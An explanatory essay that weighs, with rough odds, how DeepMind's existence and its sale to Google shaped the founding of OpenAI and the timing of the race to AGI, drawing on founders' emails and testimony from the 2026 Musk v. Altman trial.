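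An independent DeepMind would also have had trouble keeping its people. In 2012 it bid for Hinton's company with its own shares, but soon dropped out because its rivals had cash. From 2014 those rivals would have made similar offers to DeepMind's own researchers. Google kept them by paying them and making them wait for their share of the sale, and Hodson wrote in 2019 that departures were rare. This eventually stopped working, and *Behind the exit of DeepMind's CEO* (Nolan, 2026) describes low morale and a talent exodus around the time Hassabis stepped aside.

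If DeepMind had refused to sell in January 2014, it would most likely have sold a little later, with perhaps a 60% chance of a sale by the end of 2015. Google and Facebook would still have wanted the team, the Atari program was attracting attention, and investors who had put in money between 2010 and 2013 would have wanted to take their profit. Hassabis might even have got a better price. A later sale would have changed little, except that Facebook would have had another chance to buy the company.

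There is perhaps a one in four chance that Musk or another very rich person would have kept DeepMind independent. The lab would then have kept its goal and its method, but with tens of millions of dollars a year instead of hundreds of millions. It could still have written the *Nature* paper on Atari, since most of that work was already under way. AlphaGo would have been harder. An independent company could have rented a few hundred processors, but a lab of 100 people could spare far less easily than a lab of 400 so many of its best people for a game that earned nothing. DeepMind would probably have beaten a professional at least a year later than it did, or worked with a partner that had spare computers.

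That leaves perhaps a 15% chance that DeepMind would have stayed independent by earning its own money, most likely from Hassabis's planned games business. This would have been the worst outcome for the science, because the games would have taken engineers' time away from the research, as Vicarious's robots did. Axios reports that Mallaby thinks Hassabis understood this when he sold, and that Google gave him the steady funding that OpenAI and Anthropic were still looking for in 2026.

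## Whether DeepMind and its sale brought forward OpenAI and the race to AGI

OpenAI began as an attempt to stop Google from building AGI first. Sam Altman and Elon Musk launched it with Ilya Sutskever, Greg Brockman and others in December 2015, nearly two years after Google bought DeepMind. Seven of OpenAI's leaders later left to form Anthropic, and Musk founded a competitor, xAI, in 2023. Google and Meta made AGI a company-wide goal only after OpenAI's ChatGPT succeeded. If DeepMind provoked the creation of OpenAI, DeepMind's founders may have had their largest effect through rivals they didn't intend to create.

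OpenAI is also the best candidate for a replacement for DeepMind. It declared AGI as its goal, had rich backers and relied heavily on deep reinforcement learning in its early years. In June 2017 Sutskever sent Musk an update that covered robots, a program for the video game Dota 2, and "self play as a key path to AGI". If Altman and Musk would have started OpenAI anyway, a world without Hassabis would have had a lab like DeepMind about five years later. If they would not have started it without the threat of DeepMind, that world would have lacked OpenAI too.

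### The emails and meetings of 2014 and 2015

Altman ran Y Combinator (YC), which invests in very young companies. He published a blog post on AI in February 2014, the month after the sale. The sale had been in the news, so it may have prompted the post. But Altman had also been discussing AI with Peter Thiel, who had been interested in AGI since before DeepMind existed, so he might have taken up the subject anyway.

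On 25 May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that the answer to whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI was "almost definitely not". In that case, he wrote, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" and thought it could hire many of the 50 best researchers. Musk replied two hours later that this was "probably worth a conversation", according to *OpenAI Email Archives*, a collection on the forum LessWrong of emails from court records and OpenAI's posts.

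Altman was making Jaan Tallinn's displacement argument, which is weaker for a new lab than for an investor. Google would not give up its position just because Altman had hired researchers, so a second lab would add to the competition unless it got far ahead.

By 24 June Altman had a plan for seven to ten people to "create the first general AI", with a foundation owning the technology. He suggested five overseers: himself, Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar, and Dustin Moskovitz, who had already invested in Vicarious. Musk answered, "Agree on all."

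The date of that reply fits poorly with Musk's account of why OpenAI exists. He traces it to a quarrel with Larry Page, who thought AI would bring a utopia and called Musk a "specieist", someone who favours humans over digital forms of life. News accounts place the quarrel at a birthday party for Musk, who was born on 28 June. If it happened at his 2015 party, Musk had probably already agreed to Altman's plan. Walter Isaacson, Musk's biographer, dates the quarrel to 2013. That date would explain why Musk was so keen to keep DeepMind away from Google, but it would also mean that he did nothing to start a new lab for two years, until Altman wrote to him.

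DeepMind's safety board, which Google had accepted as a condition of the sale, met in August 2015 at SpaceX, Musk's rocket company. Musk had already agreed to Altman's plan in June, so the meeting can't have given him the idea. It could have made him more determined if it left him disappointed with his chances of influencing Google from the inside.

In November, Musk objected to Brockman's draft announcement, which gave OpenAI's funding as $100 million, because they would sound "hopeless relative to what Google or Facebook are spending". He wanted to announce $1 billion and promised to cover whatever other donors didn't. He gave about $38 million between December 2015 and May 2017, according to *Elon Musk tells his side of OpenAI's beginnings* (Ortutay, 2026). Moskovitz or Omidyar could have afforded that much. Musk's fame would have been harder to replace, because he was offering to call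 any researcher who hesitated.

On 11 December, the day OpenAI launched, Altman told Musk he had heard that DeepMind was about to make "massive counteroffers" to everyone at OpenAI, and that DeepMind's people were cornering researchers at the field's main conference. The next day OpenAI raised the founding team's salaries from $175,000 to $275,000. DeepMind therefore made OpenAI more expensive to start, even though it had also given the founders a reason to start it.

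### What the founders feared about DeepMind

The emails about founding OpenAI mostly mention Google. The emails about Hassabis are more vivid, but nearly all were written later. In February 2016 Musk told Brockman that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be very bad news because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". He told Brockman to pay whatever it took to hire the best people, or OpenAI would "get whipped by Deepmind".

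In September 2017 Sutskever and Brockman used this fear to argue against Musk, who was demanding control of a planned for-profit version of OpenAI. They reminded him that all of them worried about Hassabis creating an "AGI dictatorship", and said it would be a bad idea to build a company in which Musk could become the dictator.

The later emails show that fear of DeepMind kept Musk interested in OpenAI, but not that it made him start it. There is a little evidence about his views before the launch. Digitpatrox's *Google’s AI architect lived rent-free in Elon Musk’s head*, a copy of a report by Hayden Field of The Verge, quotes a 2016 email in which Musk called a dinner with Hassabis before OpenAI's founding "extremely alarming". Brockman also testified that at a dinner about AI with Altman and Musk, the first question he remembered from Musk was "Is Demis Hassabis evil?"

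The same fear later led Musk to leave OpenAI. By 2016 he was wondering whether making it a non-profit had been a mistake, since DeepMind was moving so fast. In January 2018 he wrote that OpenAI was on a path of "certain failure relative to Google", and he and Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding researchers, suggested making it part of Tesla. Shivon Zilis, then on OpenAI's board, begged Musk to find a way to slow Hassabis down. Musk left the board that year. On 26 December, in an email listed by The Tech Emails Files, he put the probability of OpenAI being relevant at 0% and wrote that humanity's future was "in the hands of Demis".

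Musk was badly wrong about OpenAI's prospects, and he may have been just as wrong about DeepMind's in 2015. But an exaggerated fear of DeepMind could have led him to help found OpenAI as easily as an accurate one.

### How far to trust the testimony

Musk sued OpenAI in 2024, claiming that Altman and Brockman had betrayed its mission as a non-profit. The trial took place in Oakland in April and May 2026, and the jury unanimously found that he had sued too late, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026). The jury therefore did not have to decide why OpenAI was founded.

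On his first day of testimony, Musk said, "The reason OpenAI exists is because Larry Page called me a 'specieist'" (*Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*, Roytburg, 2026). The story helped his argument that he had given money to a charity for humanity's benefit, because it presented him as defending humanity against Page. He also owned a competitor and was asking the court to remove Altman from OpenAI's board.

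OpenAI's witnesses had the opposite interest. Its lawyer told jurors that Musk's concern was winning the race with Google, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Elon Musk takes stand in trial vs. Sam Altman* (2026). Brockman's testimony that Musk was "fixated" on Hassabis supported that argument. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *In a trial pitting him against Elon Musk* (2026) reports Altman saying that OpenAI was started partly because no one person should control AGI. He then told a story about Musk wanting control. Both sides had a great deal of money at stake as well as their reputations, because OpenAI and Musk's AI company were both preparing to sell shares to the public.

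Still, both sides treated Google as the reason Musk acted, though neither needed to concede this. Musk said that in 2015 Google had all the money, computers and talent for AI, with "no counterbalance". OpenAI's lawyers said that he wanted to beat Google. They disagreed about whether his motive was noble, but because they were opponents, their agreement about Google is better evidence than what either side said about safety.

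Altman's May 2015 email is stronger evidence than anything he said in court, because he wrote it before there was any lawsuit. But he was asking Musk for help, and he presumably knew what Musk thought of Google. He might have left Google out of a pitch to another rich person, such as Gates. The email is therefore better evidence that fear of Google got Musk involved than that it was Altman's main motive.

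Altman also testified that he almost didn't start OpenAI because Google seemed so far ahead that it would be hopeless, according to *Musk v. Altman live updates* (Wang, 2026). This does not obviously help his side, although founders tend to emphasize the odds they faced. If he was telling the truth, DeepMind's success made a rival seem both more necessary and less likely to succeed. Anyone who says that OpenAI was a response to DeepMind has to subtract the discouraging effect from the motivating one.

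### OpenAI without DeepMind

If Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman had never met, Google in 2015 would still have had Google Brain, Geoffrey Hinton, Ray Kurzweil, a founder who had talked about AI for fifteen years, and far more computing power than anyone else. In July 2017 Sutskever estimated that Brain had about 100,000 graphics chips, and that DeepMind had rented 5,000 of them for AlphaGo. Altman could still have written almost the same email about Google.

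It would have been less persuasive, because hardly any of Brain's researchers talked publicly about building AGI. DeepMind showed Musk a specific group of people who said they would build it and seemed able to. If he hadn't invested in DeepMind and tried to buy it, Musk might have treated AGI as a distant danger and only given speeches about it. He and Altman might also have backed Vicarious, in which Musk did invest in 2014, instead of founding a new lab.

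Without DeepMind, OpenAI could have found recruiting easier or harder. Some researchers joined an AGI lab in 2015 partly because DeepMind had made the idea respectable, but DeepMind was also competing for the same people. John Schulman, who had developed Berkeley's general method for deep reinforcement learning, had an offer of $250,000 a year from DeepMind but went to OpenAI. Brockman thought Alex Graves was one of the two best scientists OpenAI lacked, but considered him loyal to DeepMind. Both men would have been easier to hire without DeepMind, if they were willing to work on something that still sounded eccentric.

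Without DeepMind, there is perhaps a one in four chance that Altman, Musk or people like them would have started a well-funded AGI lab by the end of 2015, and an even chance by the end of 2018. The odds improve after 2015 because deep learning was improving every year, and after 2017 a founder could have started with the Transformer.

### OpenAI if Google hadn't owned DeepMind

The sale to Google mattered less than DeepMind's existence, because Facebook, the most likely alternative buyer, would also have worried Musk. According to evidence in the trial, he and Altman wanted to build AI more safely than Page and Sergey Brin would at Google or Mark Zuckerberg would at Facebook. In April 2016 a journalist's assistant told Musk's office that Zuckerberg had called Musk's fears about AI "hysterical". If Facebook had bought DeepMind, Musk would probably have quarrelled with Zuckerberg instead.

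If Musk had been funding DeepMind, he would have had influence over the leading AGI lab and little reason to pay for a second one until he fell out with Hassabis. Given his later history with OpenAI, that might have happened soon.

This rough estimate uses the earlier odds for a DeepMind that refused to sell in January 2014, which were 60% for a later sale, 25% for a rich backer and 15% for living on its own earnings. It assumes that Facebook is now the only possible buyer, and that the chance of OpenAI starting by the end of 2015 is 60% if Facebook owns DeepMind, 20% if a rich backer supports it and 30% if it supports itself. The overall chance is then 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.15 × 0.3 = 0.455, or about 45%. The result depends most on the 60% chance of OpenAI starting if Facebook owns DeepMind, which could easily be too low.

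Google's money made DeepMind more frightening. In 2016, Musk wrote that DeepMind's chance of creating a "deep mind" within two or three years was probably above 10%, and he gave its resources as a reason. An independent DeepMind with a budget of tens of millions of dollars a year would have seemed easier to catch. That might have made Musk feel less urgency, but it would also have removed some of Altman's doubts about competing.

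### OpenAI if its founders hadn't feared AI

Musk and Altman had heard about the dangers of AI from people who had nothing to do with DeepMind. Both had read *Superintelligence* (2014), in which the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that machines much cleverer than people could escape human control, and both met Bostrom in 2015, according to a commenter under *OpenAI Email Archives*. Altman has credited Eliezer Yudkowsky with a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI. Musk testified that he had long been extremely concerned about AI and had tried to warn President Obama, according to ABC7 Bay Area's *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026).

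Without these fears, it is hard to see why Musk would have paid for a non-profit. He could have put the money into Tesla, which needed AI for its cars. Altman might still have wanted to found an AI company, but he would have had trouble staffing it. OpenAI acknowledged in its draft announcement that its pay was low compared with what others would offer. Sutskever testified that he turned down $6 million a year at Google, and OpenAI paid him $1.9 million in 2016. Altman reported that the team wasn't worried about DeepMind's counteroffers because DeepMind didn't have "do the right thing" on its side. People who saw no danger in Google's AI would have had little reason to accept lower pay.

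The commenter who calls the quarrel with Page interchangeable is more cynical, arguing that people like Musk and Altman want to do the most important thing in the world and believe they can do it better than anyone else. On this view, Musk would have found some other fault with his competitors. That is plausible for Musk, who founded xAI after leaving OpenAI. But ambition alone would more likely have led to an ordinary company, probably founded later, when there was something to sell.

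The table gives rough odds for a well-funded AGI lab like OpenAI. The figures for DeepMind's existence and for the fears are judgments rather than calculations.

| What is removed | Chance of such a lab by the end of 2015 | By the end of 2018 | When the odds reach 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind | 25% | 50% | End of 2018 |
| Google's ownership of DeepMind | 45% | 70% | Around the middle of 2016 |
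| Musk's and Altman's fears about AI | 15% | 40% | Around 2020 |

The fears seem to have mattered slightly more than DeepMind, but the two overlap. DeepMind probably contributed to Musk's fears. Its founders had also learned about the dangers of AGI partly from Yudkowsky's circle, so DeepMind would have been at least somewhat different without the early worry about AI.

### The story of a quiet AGI

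The Effective Altruism Forum story about a quiet route to AGI removes all these causes at once, along with OpenAI. AlexNet still appears, but companies take years longer to buy chips and build data centres. Google Brain, Microsoft and a few Chinese labs do most of the research. They use reinforcement learning to route traffic and run advertising auctions, and they invent the Transformer for translation without trying to make it much bigger. Cloud companies sell the first language models as another dull business service.

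Hobbyists then discover that far larger models trained on far more text work much better, and the big companies quietly copy them. By the start of 2027 these companies are spending billions of dollars on training. Because they have 2027 chips instead of 2024 ones, they advance very quickly and soon use powerful models inside their own businesses. They start thinking seriously about safety only when the models already run much of the economy. AGI arrives at about the same time despite the slower start, but the final stage of its development is more dangerous.

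Its author offers this story as a warning, not as evidence, to people who assume that without the safety-minded labs there would have been more time to make AI safe. The mechanism is sound, within limits. Suppose, for illustration, that a dollar buys twice as much computing every two years. A company that starts four years later can then buy four times as much computing with the same starting budget. If it also raises its budget suddenly, it may go through stages in months that took the real labs years, leaving people less time to notice problems.

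But the catch-up depends on chips improving at nearly the same rate without the demand from AI labs. In the scenario, this happens because ASML, the Dutch company with a monopoly on the most advanced chip-making machines, licenses its technology to other firms during the pandemic, which has nothing to do with DeepMind. Without that licensing, the late starters would have too few chip factories to draw on and would progress more slowly.

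It is also hard to believe that nobody at Google would have tried much larger models for so long. Sutskever told Musk in 2017 that the simplest early ideas about neural networks had been right and had only needed modern hardware. If OpenAI had never existed, he would probably have stayed at Google, where Brain had 100,000 chips, and argued for bigger networks there. His managers might have refused to release the results, but they would be unlikely to have left the discovery to hobbyists.

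The prediction about safety is more believable. Legg asked job applicants about the dangers of AGI, and Musk and Altman used those dangers to recruit. Companies that came to language models through translation and customer service would have had less reason to employ people who thought about catastrophe. They would still have wanted models that didn't insult customers, so some of the practical work on controlling models would have happened anyway. But the story removes Hinton's and Bostrom's worries as well as DeepMind's, which is a much bigger change than preventing DeepMind's three founders from meeting in London. In most worlds without DeepMind, Bostrom's book would still have been published and Hinton could still have changed his mind, so there would have been some public argument about the dangers.

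### Whether profit would have started the same race

Many people think this history doesn't matter much, because companies would have raced to build AI for the money anyway. The 2012 auction of Hinton's company supports this view. Once anyone had shown that a chatbot could attract a hundred million users, every large technology company would have wanted one, whatever its founders thought about AGI.

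This argument is convincing about the race after ChatGPT, but it explains much less about 2015, when an AGI lab had nothing to sell. OpenAI's early donors expected no return, and its best-known researcher, Sutskever, gave up most of his salary. He now estimates that his stake is worth about $7 billion, but he could not have counted on that when he joined a non-profit. Profit became the main motive later. According to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*, Altman testified that turning OpenAI into a for-profit company was the only way to raise enough money to develop powerful AI safely. That claim serves his interests, but the cost of the computers makes it believable.

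Google's behaviour is also evidence that the profit motive would not have produced the same race at the same time. Google had the Transformer first, but OpenAI released a chatbot to the public before it did. Google had good reasons to be careful, because a chatbot makes things up and might replace its very profitable search business. A new lab has no such business to protect. So profit would probably have brought a race eventually, but an outsider may have been necessary to start it early.

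### Whether a DeepMind lead was the better outcome

Some people who worry about AI think the real damage came from giving DeepMind a competitor. One commenter under *OpenAI Email Archives* argues that Hassabis has ordinary humane values, and that a clear lead for his project would have been about the best outcome anyone could expect. In this view, the leading lab could have slowed down near AGI without being overtaken, but Musk's support for OpenAI removed that option. Musk now partly agrees. According to The News International's *Elon Musk says OpenAI was meant to challenge Google, not dominate AI* (2026), he told *The Economist* in July 2026 that he had backed OpenAI to offset Google's grip on AI and had ended up speeding up the race. He cited Anthropic's split from OpenAI as one effect he hadn't foreseen.

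Another commenter is less sure about Hassabis because he is a champion at Diplomacy, a board game that players win by betraying their allies at the right moment. A hobby is weak evidence of his character. A stronger reason for doubt is that he didn't own DeepMind. Google refused to let the lab become independent, so any lead it gained would have been Google's too, and Hassabis could have slowed down only for as long as Google's managers agreed.

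The lead was also unlikely to last. DeepMind's success alarmed Musk, and if it hadn't, it would have alarmed someone else with a few tens of millions of dollars to spend. DeepMind's founders can be praised for putting a careful lab in front, but its lead also invited competitors. That lead might have lasted longer if they had published less and avoided the press, but then they would have found it harder to recruit and to convince Google that they were worth the money.

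### How much of the ambition passed through OpenAI

Apart from its influence on OpenAI, DeepMind seems to have had a modest effect on other people's ambitions. The companies it may have inspired, such as NNAISENSE and GoodAI, stayed small. The large organisations that now openly pursue AGI either came out of OpenAI, as Anthropic did, or changed course after ChatGPT. Nearly all of DeepMind's influence on the race therefore came through its role in prompting OpenAI's founding, which depended heavily on Musk and Altman.

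How much DeepMind brought the race forward also depends on how much OpenAI sped up language models, which is a separate dispute. If a lab that started by the end of 2018 could still have done OpenAI's work on language models in time, there is about a 50% chance that removing DeepMind would also have removed OpenAI's contribution. If that contribution brought the race forward by three years, DeepMind's expected effect through OpenAI would be half of that, or eighteen months. It would be six months if OpenAI brought the race forward by only one year, and zero if Google or another company would have released a comparable chatbot at the same time. The 50% is probably a little low, since a lab founded in 2018 would have had less time to build a team than OpenAI did.
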